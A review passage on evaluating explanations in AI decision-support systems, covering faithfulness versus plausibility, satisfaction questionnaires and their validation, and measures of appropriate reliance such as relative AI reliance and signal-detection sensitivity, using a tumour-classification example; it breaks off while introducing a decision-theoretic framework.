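# Explanation quality in AI decision support: user satisfaction, accuracy and the judging of AI outputs

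## What explanations in decision support are for

A decision-support system recommends an answer, and a person, typically someone like a doctor, loan officer or judge, makes the final decision. Many of these systems also show something to help the person judge the recommendation, such as marks on an image, a paragraph of reasons or a percentage. All of these count as explanations, and the research field that builds and tests them is called explainable AI, or XAI. In practice, an explanation is useful for decision support if it helps people accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones.

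*Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, includes a design by Stumpf, Teso and Daly for a user study in which a doctor classifies a tumour from an image. The task is an illustration and doesn't describe any clinic's actual software. There are five types of tumour, from 1 (least dangerous) to 5 (most dangerous), and types 2 and 3 look much alike. The doctor might lean towards type 2 while the screen shows "type 3", a heat map over the tumour's ragged lower edge, and the figure 78%. The recommendation is "type 3". The explanation is everything else on the screen, in this case the heat map and the 78%. The final decision is whatever the doctor enters in the patient's file.

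A doctor's reliance on the system is appropriate when she accepts a right answer or overrides a wrong one. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Reducing one error can increase the other. In the seminar's design, the system is wrong on 3 of 20 images, so a doctor who accepts every answer without looking at the heat maps scores 17. If the heat maps make her more critical, she might catch two of the three errors but also override four right answers, which would lower her score to 15. Grading the explanation by itself would miss this drop. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the US defence research agency DARPA, urged researchers to evaluate the person and the machine as one working system.

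### Kinds of explanation

The heat map is a form of feature highlighting, which marks the parts of the input that most influenced the answer. Software can draw one by covering each region of the image in turn and recording how much the answer changes. If hiding the ragged edge changes the answer from type 3 to type 2, the edge counts as important.

The screen could instead show similar examples, such as an earlier image with a confirmed diagnosis of type 3, or a typical specimen of the class. The choice of example matters, and Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) warn in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that random ones may not help at all. A rule states a condition and its result, such as "an irregular edge plus a diameter above some limit gives type 3". A counterfactual states a change that would have altered the answer, such as "the answer would be type 2 if the edge were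 smooth". Counterfactuals suit close calls between neighbouring classes. Free text gives the reasons in ordinary sentences. Early expert systems assembled these sentences from their own rules, but a language model can now write them for almost any answer, including its own.

All of these are rationales, meaning explanations that give reasons for one answer. A confidence score is the system's stated probability that its answer is right, 78% in the example, and gives no reasons. Alternative answers show what else the system rated as likely, such as type 2 at 19%. They can be a ranked list or a prediction set, which is a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95 times in 100. Calling a bare percentage an explanation stretches the everyday meaning of the word, but it serves the same purpose on the screen as the heat map.

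### Faithful, plausible, satisfying, useful

People who praise an explanation may mean different things. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that researchers often conflate. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's answer, and plausible if it convinces people. A heat map that marks a tumour's ragged edge is plausible but unfaithful if the model relied on a ruler that happened to lie beside the tumour in the photograph.

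Satisfaction depends on how the user feels after working with the system. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the AI system, and provide a questionnaire to measure it, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. An onlooker might find the heat map convincing while the doctor still feels that she has no idea when the system fails. Satisfaction also differs from usefulness, which depends on whether she makes better decisions with the explanation than without it.

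Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from an invented case that better user performance is no evidence that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. In their example, a system classifies texts and highlights parts of each text as its explanation. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they accept more of the right answers and do better at the task. The highlights help users by signalling whether the answer is right, but they have nothing to do with how the model reached it.

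Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that asking people cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone able to tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers test the model instead. In an erasure test, they delete the parts of the input that the explanation ranks as most important and check that the answer changes, or delete the least important parts and check that it does not. Another test feeds the model two similar inputs that get the same answer and checks that the explanations are similar too. Every such test depends on an assumption, which for erasure tests is that parts of the input contribute to the answer independently of one another. Jacovi and Goldberg report this assumption without endorsing it. They expect no method to pass every test on every input and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

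Language models produce fluent reasons so easily that the gap between plausible and faithful explanations has become harder to ignore. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) conjectures that the gap arises because developers train these models partly on human ratings of their answers, an objective that may conflict with giving faithful accounts of the model's own workings. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions, their results can vary across tasks and models, and validating faithfulness remains an open problem.

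An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring system discriminates needs a faithful explanation, and Stumpf and colleagues put fidelity (their word for faithfulness) among the most important criteria for audits. It is less clear whether a doctor needs one for a single decision. At the same seminar, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defined an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not describe what the model did. A doctor can use such an argument if she can check its facts and steps against the image. But if the model relied on the ruler, she won't learn that from a sound argument about the edge, and the model may then misjudge the next patient, whose photograph may show a ruler and a harmless tumour. The seminar's report is stricter and recommends that researchers check an explanation's technical soundness before they run user studies on it.

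### From satisfaction to better decisions: a hypothesis

In 2018, Hoffman and colleagues set out in detail how a satisfying explanation might also improve decisions. Their account centers on a user's mental model, or understanding of the AI system. Initial instruction gives the user a rough mental model, and experience with the system, including its explanations, refines it.

The chain begins with a good explanation. Independent judges can assess this goodness in advance, from the explanation itself, using a checklist of qualities such as sufficient detail and completeness. A good explanation should satisfy the people who then use the system, and satisfied users should build a better mental model. The doctor, for example, might learn that the system relies on edges and makes mistakes on blurred images. This knowledge should lead her to appropriate trust, which means trusting the system where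 it is reliable and mistrusting it where it is not. She should then perform better, because she overrides the system on blurred images and accepts its answers on sharp ones.

Hoffman and colleagues propose these links as hypotheses, and any of them can fail. A good explanation may leave users unsatisfied, because what counts as an explanation depends on what they already know and what they are trying to do. The link from satisfaction to understanding looks even weaker. Psychologists have documented an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people overrate their grasp of complex systems, and Mueller and colleagues point out in their 2021 review that more explanatory material may make a system feel more trustworthy without improving anyone's understanding. Hoffman and colleagues also caution against taking good performance as proof of a good mental model, citing research from the 1980s in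 which operators could run a simulated industrial process well with a limited and even incorrect understanding of it.

The later journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), keeps the hypotheses about performance but calls the diagram behind them "early" and "deficient" as a psychological model. It also adds a caution, missing from the corresponding passage in the 2018 text, that people may say they feel satisfied with an explanation when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

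Later experiments test these links, though many test only the first few. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) compared visual explanations alone with the same visuals plus text from a language model. The text raised participants' self-reported understanding and trust in the system. A statistical analysis was consistent with the feeling of understanding accounting for part of the rise in trust, but it does not establish a cause because the experimenters measured that feeling without varying it independently. More trust is also not necessarily appropriate trust, since a doctor who trusts the system more is worse off if it is wrong about the tumour.

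### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by who takes part and what they do. Both affect how much researchers can learn from a study about the doctor's decision.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For example, researchers might measure whether explanations help doctors catch more errors when making diagnoses. A shorter or partial version of the task still qualifies if the participants are domain experts. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for a demanding baseline, which is how much human-written explanations help other people do the same task.

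Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, say what change to the input would produce a different answer, or read an explanation and predict the system's answer. Prediction is a common proxy task, a study task that stands in for the real decision. Lay participants are cheaper and easier to find than doctors. But a participant can reliably predict that the system will answer "type 3" without knowing whether that answer is right.

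Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants. Researchers score the explanation on a formal property, such as how few features it mentions, and treat the score as a stand-in for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the property, though they also allow it for immature methods and when a human experiment would be unethical.

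The less demanding levels of evaluation are useful only if their results carry over to the real task. When Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote, nobody had established which formal properties or simplified tasks predict success in which applications, and they listed this as an open problem. Four years later, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language-processing models, noted that researchers in that field rarely did application-grounded evaluation because it takes a lot of time and serves only one application.

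### How many papers test explanations on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) estimated how many explainable AI papers test their methods on people. They searched Scopus, a database of scholarly publications, and found 18,254 papers and preprints on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had a title or abstract containing phrases such as "user evaluation", "human experiment" or "end-user feedback". Three people scored each of the 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested their method on people in some way.

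The second search is the weak point because its list of terms includes "experiment", "test", "trial" and "interview" but neither "study" nor "participants". A paper whose abstract mentioned "a user study with 60 participants" but contained no other matching phrase would have been counted as having no human evidence. So would any paper that described its experiment only in the main text. The 0.7% is therefore best treated as a minimum, and the true share is probably well above it.

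Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. A 2023 survey they cite suggests that it could be higher, at least in some parts of the field. In that survey, Nauta and colleagues reviewed 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five included an evaluation with users. The two collections of papers differ, so neither figure corrects the other. The exact share is unknown, but papers that test on people are a clear minority in both collections.

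The 128 papers also met only a low standard. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many recruited college students even where the eventual users would be pilots or doctors. Many asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they thought the method was explainable. These answers record participants' impressions of the explanation but don't show whether they would have noticed a wrong answer.

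## Questionnaires that measure satisfaction with an explanation

A single yes-or-no question about whether a system seems explainable is a crude measure, since people may interpret "explainable" differently. A rating scale instead uses several statements, called items. Users rate their agreement with each one, usually from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), and researchers add up or average the answers. The result means little unless the items belong together and measure what the researchers intended, so the people who build a scale usually check for both first.

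### How researchers check a scale

Internal consistency is the degree to which people who agree with one item also agree with the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1} \cdot \frac{V - (v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_k)}{V}$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $v_1$, $v_2$ and so on are the variances of the answers to each item (how widely they spread), and $V$ is the variance of people's total scores. Suppose a scale has eight items, each with a variance of 1. If the answers to different items are unrelated, the totals have a variance of 8, which is the sum of the item variances, so alpha is 0. If each person gives the same answer to all eight items, the totals have a variance of 64 and alpha is 1. Researchers commonly accept values above 0.7.

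A high alpha doesn't reveal what the items measure. Eight items about whether the screen looks attractive could also reach 0.9. Content validity is the degree to which the items cover the right subject, and researchers usually assess it by asking experts whether each item belongs in the scale. Hoffman and colleagues add a check of discriminant validity, by which they mean that good explanations should score higher than bad ones. (Psychologists more often use the term for something else, namely that a scale doesn't overlap too much with scales for other qualities.)

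### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale and the Goodness Checklist

Hoffman and colleagues based both their questionnaires on earlier research into what makes explanations good. Independent judges answer the yes-or-no questions in the Goodness Checklist before users work with the system, and users fill in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale afterwards.

| Topic | Satisfaction Scale: the user rates whether the explanation… | Goodness Checklist: the judge decides whether the explanation… |
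|---|---|---|
| Understanding | makes clear how the tool works | helps the judge understand how the tool works |
| Satisfaction | is satisfying | is satisfying |
| Detail | has enough detail | has enough detail |
| Completeness | seems complete | is complete enough |
| Use | tells the user how to use the tool | helps the judge know how to use the tool |
| Goals | is useful for the user's own goals | (no such item) |
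| Accuracy | shows how accurate the tool is | conveys how accurate or reliable the tool is |
| Trust | lets the user judge when to trust the tool and when not to | conveys how trustworthy the tool is |

The two lists are nearly the same, but the answers can differ because different people give them at different times. An independent radiologist might decide that a heat map with a short caption has enough detail, while the doctor who has to choose between tumour types 2 and 3 might find that it has far too little. But the checklist is less objective than its purpose suggests, because a judge who says that an explanation is satisfying, or that it helped her understand the tool, is describing her own reaction to it.

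### How strong the validation is

The scale began with nine items. At a DARPA-sponsored meeting of explainable AI researchers, 35 people, only three of whom identified as psychologists, rated each item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary for measuring explanation satisfaction. Many were confused by a statement that the explanation contained irrelevant details, so Hoffman and colleagues dropped it. It was the only item on which agreement counted against the explanation, so a user who agrees with all eight remaining items without reading them gives the explanation a high score.

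Hoffman and colleagues counted the ratings generously. They combined "essential" with "useful but not essential", so an item that all 35 raters considered useful but dispensable would have received a perfect score. They converted the shares of approving raters to a scale from -1 to +1, where a score above zero means that more than half approved. The average was 0.60 among computer scientists but 0.43 among those with doctorates, below the minimum of 0.50 cited in the 2018 preprint. Hoffman and colleagues still treat the whole range as reasonably high agreement because they had a relatively large number of raters.

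The preprint also reports an alpha of 0.86, which would normally count as good. However, the figure comes directly after the ratings from the DARPA meeting, and the preprint mentions no other respondents up to that point. If alpha was calculated from those ratings, it measures how consistently researchers judged the importance of the items, not how consistently users answer them. The reported average correlation between items, 0.71, is also hard to reconcile with this alpha, because eight items with that correlation and similar variances would have an alpha of about 0.95.

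In the test comparing good and bad explanations, Hoffman and colleagues recruited eight volunteers, all students or junior researchers at the lead author's institute. The volunteers rated explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones give directions. Experts had written the good versions, and the researchers wrote the bad ones to be sparse, partly irrelevant and in places false. None of the texts explained an AI recommendation, so the volunteers had no advice to accept or reject.

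Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00, with a reported p-value below .08. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the quality of the explanation had no effect, and the usual cut-off is .05. The reported p-value doesn't match the printed test statistic, an F of .455 with 1 and 6 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about .53. The most likely cause is a misplaced decimal point, because the printed means and standard deviations, with four volunteers in each group, give an F of 4.55 and a p-value of about .077.

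The mean for the good explanations is given as 42.75, but eight items scored from 1 to 5 can add up to at most 40. The volunteers may have filled in the longer, nine-item version, which has a maximum of 45, although the preprint describes the test as using the scale that came out of the expert ratings. The preprint concludes from these checks that the scale "is valid", which is too strong a claim for a test with eight people, an extreme contrast between the texts and a result that misses the usual cut-off.

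The 2023 journal version, *Measures for explainable AI*, makes more modest claims. It leaves out the alpha, the content-validity figures and the results of the good-against-bad test. It describes its authors' evaluations as "small-scale, targeted studies", calls for further psychometric research (into how well the scales measure) and says that the scales are not final. The scale's reputation is stronger than this evidence supports. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) cites the 2023 article for the scale and describes the scale as tested for content, construct and discriminant validity.

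### Beliefs about accuracy and trust

The last two items in the table matter most for decision support because they concern how accurate the system is and when to trust it. They measure only what users believe about their own ability to judge the system, not whether users rely on it appropriately.

In the tumour example, the system is right on 17 of 20 images. A doctor could agree strongly that the explanation shows how accurate the system is, and then guess that it was right on 12. She could also agree strongly that the explanation lets her judge when to trust the system, and then accept all three wrong answers. Neither mistake would lower her satisfaction score, and overconfidence would raise it. To test whether she can make these judgements, researchers would have to ask her to estimate the system's accuracy and record which answers she accepted. This is why some experiments measure ratings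 and decisions separately.

When interpreting satisfaction scores, it is easy to mistake people's belief in their ability for the ability itself. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) studied 10 machine learning novices and 10 experts who used a program for building classifiers without writing code. The program offered three kinds of explanation, all based on how input features affected a classifier's predictions. One group studied the explanations one after another and the other studied them together, but no group worked without explanations. On the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, the median answer was 5 for usefulness and accuracy and 4 for the other six items. Cronbach's alpha was 0.74, lower than the 0.86 in the 2018 preprint.

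Participants also filled in a questionnaire about trust in automation, and many agreed that the system was predictable and that they had confidence in it. Abarca and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations improved participants' ability to judge when to rely on the model. But participants produced, read and compared explanations, and never had to accept or reject predictions. Without a group that saw no explanations, the study can't show that confidence improved either. The trust questionnaire had an alpha of only 0.60, which Abarca and colleagues call questionable.

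### Other questionnaires

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller published the System Causability Scale in 2020. Causability is roughly how well an explanation helps its user understand causes. The scale has ten items that users rate from 1 to 5, and it is based on the System Usability Scale, a short questionnaire about how easy a product is to use. Some items concern the explanation, such as its detail and completeness, while others concern the circumstances, such as whether it arrived in time. *Measures for explainable AI* points out that the questionnaire combines the quality of the explanation with the user's satisfaction with it, although the two are separable.

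According to Wijekoon and colleagues, the only validation of the System Causability Scale was one small pilot study in medicine. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) write that the scale's designers aimed for brevity rather than absolute validity. This makes it a reasonable choice for quick feedback on a prototype, but a weak basis for claiming that one system gives better explanations than another.

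#### XEQ: repeated interaction

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale and the Goodness Checklist treat an explanation as a single message. But a rejected loan applicant might ask why she was rejected, then what would help next time, then how the bank calculated her risk score. Wijekoon and colleagues built the XAI Experience Quality scale, or XEQ, to rate such an exchange as a whole. Its 18 items fall under four headings: learning, utility (help with the task), fulfilment (whether the experience met the user's needs) and engagement (the quality of the interaction).

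Wijekoon and colleagues started with 33 items from the Goodness Checklist, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a trust scale by Hoffman and colleagues, and the System Causability Scale. They added seven of their own about interaction, then merged and reworded items to reduce the pool to 32. Thirteen explainable AI experts rated how relevant each item was. Researchers usually keep an item if at least 78% of experts find it relevant, but Wijekoon and colleagues lowered the threshold slightly to keep four items that 10 of the 13 had approved, including the statement that the experience was satisfying. Average approval across the final 18 items was 88%, just short of the 90% target, and all 13 experts agreed on only four items.

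The pilot study had 238 participants, many more than the one for the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Each participant took the role of either a student using a rule-based chatbot that recommends courses or a welfare applicant using a website with a decision-tree classifier. About half saw a version designed to be good, and the rest saw one whose explanations were less varied and poorly suited to the user's questions and knowledge. The good versions averaged 70.96 out of 90 and the poor ones 57.97. Alpha was 0.96. When 35 participants rated the chatbot again four weeks later, their two scores had a correlation of 0.76, so the ratings were fairly stable.

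However, individual scores overlapped a great deal. A statistical model used participants' answers to predict which version each had seen, and it was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Participants also watched the interactions on video, and their ratings may differ from those of people who ask the questions themselves.

Wijekoon and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two applications and didn't compare XEQ with existing scales on the same participants. They plan further trials on medical systems. They also don't show that a higher score goes with better decisions. One item is the statement that the experience helped the user make more informed decisions, but agreement with it only shows what the user believes, and the pilot study didn't record any decisions that could confirm it.

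#### The Feature Understandability Scale: the inputs

An explanation such as "the bank rejected the application because of low character" doesn't help someone who doesn't know what "character" means or how the bank measured it. Rossberg and colleagues therefore ask people about the inputs, or features, that an explanation would mention. Their questionnaire has eight items for numerical features, such as a credit score, and nine for categorical features, such as the stage of a tumour. Some items are about the feature itself, such as whether the user knows what it represents. The others are about its link to the outcome, such as whether the feature is important and whether using it is fair.

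Rossberg and colleagues refined the items through six expert interviews, two small focus groups and a pilot study with 89 people. They recruited 1,440 participants, who each rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring without working with an AI system. They used half of the sample to find groups of items with related answers, and the other half to check that the same groups appeared. In both the numerical and the categorical version, two groups fitted the answers much better than one.

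This is good evidence about the structure of the questionnaire, but it doesn't show whether the items measure understanding. Rossberg and colleagues define understanding as grasping a concept well enough to explain it to someone else, but their participants never had to explain anything. They only rated statements such as "I know what this feature measures". The questionnaire also includes items about the outcome, so an applicant who understands what a postcode is may still give it a lower score for understandability because she thinks it unfair for a bank to use it.

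Rossberg and colleagues claim that their scale improves explanations by identifying features that people understand, but they leave testing this to a future user study. They add that limiting a model to these features may reduce its accuracy, because the features people understand best may not be the most informative. Omitting obscure features only from the explanation would avoid that loss, but the explanation would then leave out some of what influenced the model. They want other researchers to repeat the work with new samples, and warn that they may have missed relevant items.

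### Comparing scores between studies

Researchers often adapt these questionnaires, which makes results hard to compare. The 2023 version of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale changes the first item from understanding how the tool works to knowing how it works. Several XEQ items refer to the whole experience, whereas the older scales refer to one explanation. Such small changes can alter the answers, because a user may know that a system relies on the edges of a tumour without feeling that she understands why, and she may find one explanation satisfying but the whole experience tedious.

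Questionnaires also differ in length, which makes their total scores hard to compare. A score of 32 is high on an eight-item scale with a maximum of 40, but very low on XEQ, where the maximum is 90. Averaging per item puts both on a range from 1 to 5, but an average of 4 still reflects different questions. Papers also summarise the answers differently. The 2018 preprint gives average totals, while Abarca and colleagues give a median for each item. The safest comparison is between groups in the same study who answered identical items, and publishing the exact wording lets other researchers repeat that comparison.

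## How studies measure whether users judge outputs better

To test whether an explanation helps people judge a system's answers, researchers must let people accept or reject those answers and then count their mistakes. This requires cases with known right answers, such as images of tumours whose type a biopsy later established. A sound experiment randomly assigns participants to three groups. One group classifies the images without AI help, one also sees the system's recommendation (the AI-only condition), and one sees the recommendation with an explanation. All participants make the final decision themselves, whereas in a proxy task they might only predict the system's answer.

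### Why the AI-only condition matters

Suppose doctors classify 70% of images correctly on their own, 80% with an AI recommendation, and 80% with the recommendation and a heat map. A study without the recommendation-only condition would find that doctors with heat maps beat unaided doctors by 10 points, but it couldn't show that the whole gain came from the recommendation.

Recommendations shift people's decisions even without an explanation. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed 10 datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, where the advice came from systems such as a text classifier, a deepfake detector and a statistical model of reoffending. Their estimates imply that unexplained advice made people about 5.5 points more accurate when it was right and about 5.3 points less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the advice helped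 overall. Researchers who compared explained advice only with people working alone would therefore credit the explanation with an improvement that the advice produces by itself.

### Error rates and first answers

The share of wrong recommendations should also be realistic, but that can leave few errors to study. If a system is wrong on 3 of 20 images, each doctor has only three chances to catch an error, so researchers often add more errors. They then learn more about how people handle wrong advice, but they can no longer use the study's overall accuracy to estimate accuracy in a clinic. Participants who notice the extra errors may also become warier than they would be with the real system.

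In many studies, participants give their own answer before they see the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice, and 20 of them used this procedure. Without a first answer, researchers can't tell whether a doctor who agrees with the system changed her mind or already held that view. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, also see an ethical difference between wrong advice that leads someone to abandon a correct answer and wrong advice given to someone who would have been wrong anyway.

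Asking users for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice changes the task. A doctor who has already classified an image may stick to her answer, or she may examine the advice more critically because she has thought about the image. In some workplaces, people don't have time to answer twice. Schemmer and colleagues therefore regard these measurements as an approximation of how people behave with real systems.

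### Counting what people do with advice

This invented example illustrates the common measures. A doctor classifies 20 images, sees the system's answer to each, and can then revise her own.

| First answer | System's answer | Images | What the doctor does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 12 | Keeps her answer every time |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | Switches to the system's answer on 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 2 | Switches on 1, keeps her answer on 1 |
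| Wrong | Wrong (same type) | 1 | Keeps her answer |

She was right on 14 images before the advice and 16 after it. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the system's, here 17 of 20, or 85%. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user adopts the system's answer. She initially disagreed on seven images and switched on four, which gives 57%.

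Neither the agreement fraction nor the switch fraction depends on whether the system was right. A colleague with the same first answers could switch on two of the five images where the system is right and on both images where it is wrong. Her fractions would also be 85% and 57%, but she would end with 14 right answers, the same number as before she saw the advice.

Schemmer and colleagues separate these two doctors with a pair of ratios. Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the user was wrong at first and the AI was right:

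$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers that the user corrected}}{\text{all wrong first answers when the AI was right}}$$

Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the user was right at first and the AI was wrong:

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers that the user kept}}{\text{all right first answers when the AI was wrong}}$$

On the two ratios, the doctor in the table scores 3 of 5 (60%) and 1 of 2 (50%), while her colleague scores 40% and 0%. Both ratios leave out the images on which the user and the system agreed from the start, because those images cannot show whether the user relied on the system.

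The ratios also help explain when a person improves on the system's results. The doctor corrects the system on one image but rejects its right answer on two others, so she gets 16 right, one fewer than the system's 17. To beat the system, she would have to correct more errors than she introduces.

### The hotel review experiment

Schemmer and colleagues used the two ratios in an online experiment in 2023. They recruited 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and analysed the answers of 199. Participants classified each review, saw a text classifier's answer and could then revise their own, with a bonus of 12 cents for every right answer. The 100 people in the AI-only condition saw only the classifier's answer. The other 99 also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the classifier most, as estimated by LIME, a widely used program.

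| | AI-only condition | With highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.59% | 38.87% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.87% | 69.45% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.50% | 53.85% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.94% | 56.30% |

With highlighting, people corrected more of their wrong first answers, although the p-value was .05, right at the usual cut-off. Their accuracy rose by 2.45 points, while accuracy in the AI-only condition fell by 1.56, and the difference between these changes was significant. But the two groups' final accuracies did not differ significantly. The highlighting group had also started 1.65 points lower, which accounts for about two fifths of the difference between the changes.

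The data are too imprecise to support Schemmer and colleagues' conclusion that people did more than simply follow the AI more often. They reason that simply following it more often would also have significantly reduced relative self-reliance. Relative self-reliance did fall slightly, and the reported test result doesn't rule out a true drop as large as the nine-point rise in relative AI reliance.

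The experiment also used an unusual mix of cases. The classifier was 86% accurate on its own test data, but the researchers chose 16 reviews of which it classified only 8 correctly. Participants did not know how accurate it was, and most people do little better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so they had little basis for judging the advice, with or without highlighting. Still, the experiment found a difference between the two groups that a questionnaire would have missed, since their ratings of trust in the AI were almost identical (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7).

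### When the more persuasive explanation wins

A hypothetical example shows how much the mix of right and wrong recommendations matters. Each case has two possible answers, so anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation gives the right answer. When people see the AI's recommendation without an explanation, they accept 90% of right recommendations and 60% of wrong ones. Explanation A makes them more likely to accept both kinds. Explanation B halves their acceptance of wrong recommendations to 30% and leaves their acceptance of right ones unchanged.

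| | Accept when right | Accept when wrong | Accuracy if the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases | Accuracy if the AI is right in 95 of 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-only condition | 90% | 60% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Explanation A | 95% | 80% | 80% | 91.25% |
| Explanation B | 90% | 30% | 86% | 89% |

If the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, people with explanation A accept 76 of its right answers and reject 4 of its 20 wrong ones, so they make 80 correct decisions. People with explanation B accept 72 right answers and reject 14 wrong ones, so they make 86. Explanation B is clearly better because it raises accuracy to 86%, while A leaves it at the AI's own 80%.

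With an AI that is right in 95 cases, explanation A instead beats B by more than two points, because there are so few errors to catch that readiness to accept outputs raises users' scores. The order reverses when the AI is right about 91% of the time. People who accepted everything without looking would score 95%, higher than any group in the table.

Explanation A has not helped its users judge the AI's answers. They accept four of the five wrong recommendations, while users of explanation B accept one or two. A hospital that compared only overall accuracy would choose A and might not notice the problem until the system got worse, for example because a new scanner produced images unlike those the system was trained on.

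### Signal detection: telling right from wrong

Signal detection theory separates people's ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones from their general readiness to accept. It assumes that each recommendation makes a more or less credible impression on the user, and that she accepts it if the impression exceeds some threshold. Right recommendations seem more credible on average, but the two kinds overlap. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, as *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) explains for alarm systems. Researchers calculate it from two acceptance rates:

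$$d' = z(\text{share of right recommendations accepted}) - z(\text{share of wrong recommendations accepted})$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about -1. In the constructed example, the AI-only condition has a sensitivity of 1.28 - 0.25, or about 1.0. Explanation A lowers it to about 0.8, and Explanation B raises it to about 1.8. These values don't depend on how often the AI is right, as long as people's acceptance rates stay the same.

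A second quantity, the response bias $c$, describes where the threshold lies:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(\text{right accepted}) + z(\text{wrong accepted})]$$

A negative bias means that people tend to accept the AI's outputs, and a positive bias means that they tend to reject them. The bias is about -0.8 in the AI-only condition, -1.2 with explanation A and -0.4 with explanation B. Explanation A did better with the more accurate AI entirely because people had a lower threshold for accepting its outputs.

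$d'$ cannot be calculated if someone accepts all or none of the recommendations of one kind, because $z$ is then infinite. This happens often when each person sees only a few errors. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), a study in which people sorted images into hazardous and safe, used a standard correction that replaces a share of 0 with $0.5/n$ and a share of 1 with $(n-0.5)/n$, where $n$ is the number of trials. The correction changes the result considerably when there are few trials. For example, a doctor who accepts all three wrong answers would count as accepting 83% of them.

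A high sensitivity can also come from the user's own skill at the task. Suppose a user ignores the AI's recommendations and is right 80% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. If there are two possible answers, her decisions will match 80% of the AI's right recommendations and 20% of its wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.7. Comparing sensitivity with that in the AI-only condition helps, because random assignment should make the groups about equally skilled.

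Berger and colleagues deal with the problem by counting only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Across their datasets, people adopted the AI's advice in 34% of these cases when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Entering these rates in the formulas gives a sensitivity of about 0.4 and a response bias of about 0.6. People had trouble telling good advice from bad and mostly stuck to their first answer, and explanations did not clearly change either tendency overall.

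The same calculation works for the hotel reviews, because relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people resisted. Based on the group averages, sensitivity was about 0.04 in the AI-only condition and 0.23 with highlighted words. These rough figures suggest that people in the AI-only condition could barely tell right advice from wrong, and that those who saw the highlighting did only slightly better. Bias also fell, from about 0.6 to 0.4, so part of the benefit probably came from people being more willing to switch to the AI's advice.

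### Comparing people with an ideal user

All the measures so far treat a decision as good if it turns out to be right. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, object that a reasonable decision can turn out badly. A doctor may correctly judge from a photograph that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis, even though this patient has psoriasis. Counting right answers also treats all errors alike. If missing a melanoma is far worse than ordering an unnecessary test, the doctor may do best to act as if the patient has melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely.

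Decision theory handles both points by assigning a payoff to each outcome and finding the choice with the highest expected payoff given what the person knew. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to compare real users with an ideal one. The ideal user sees the case, the real user's first answer and the AI's answer. The ideal user also knows how likely each answer is to be right in such a case, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff.

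The framework uses four scores. With a payoff of one point for each right answer, they might look like this for 100 cases:

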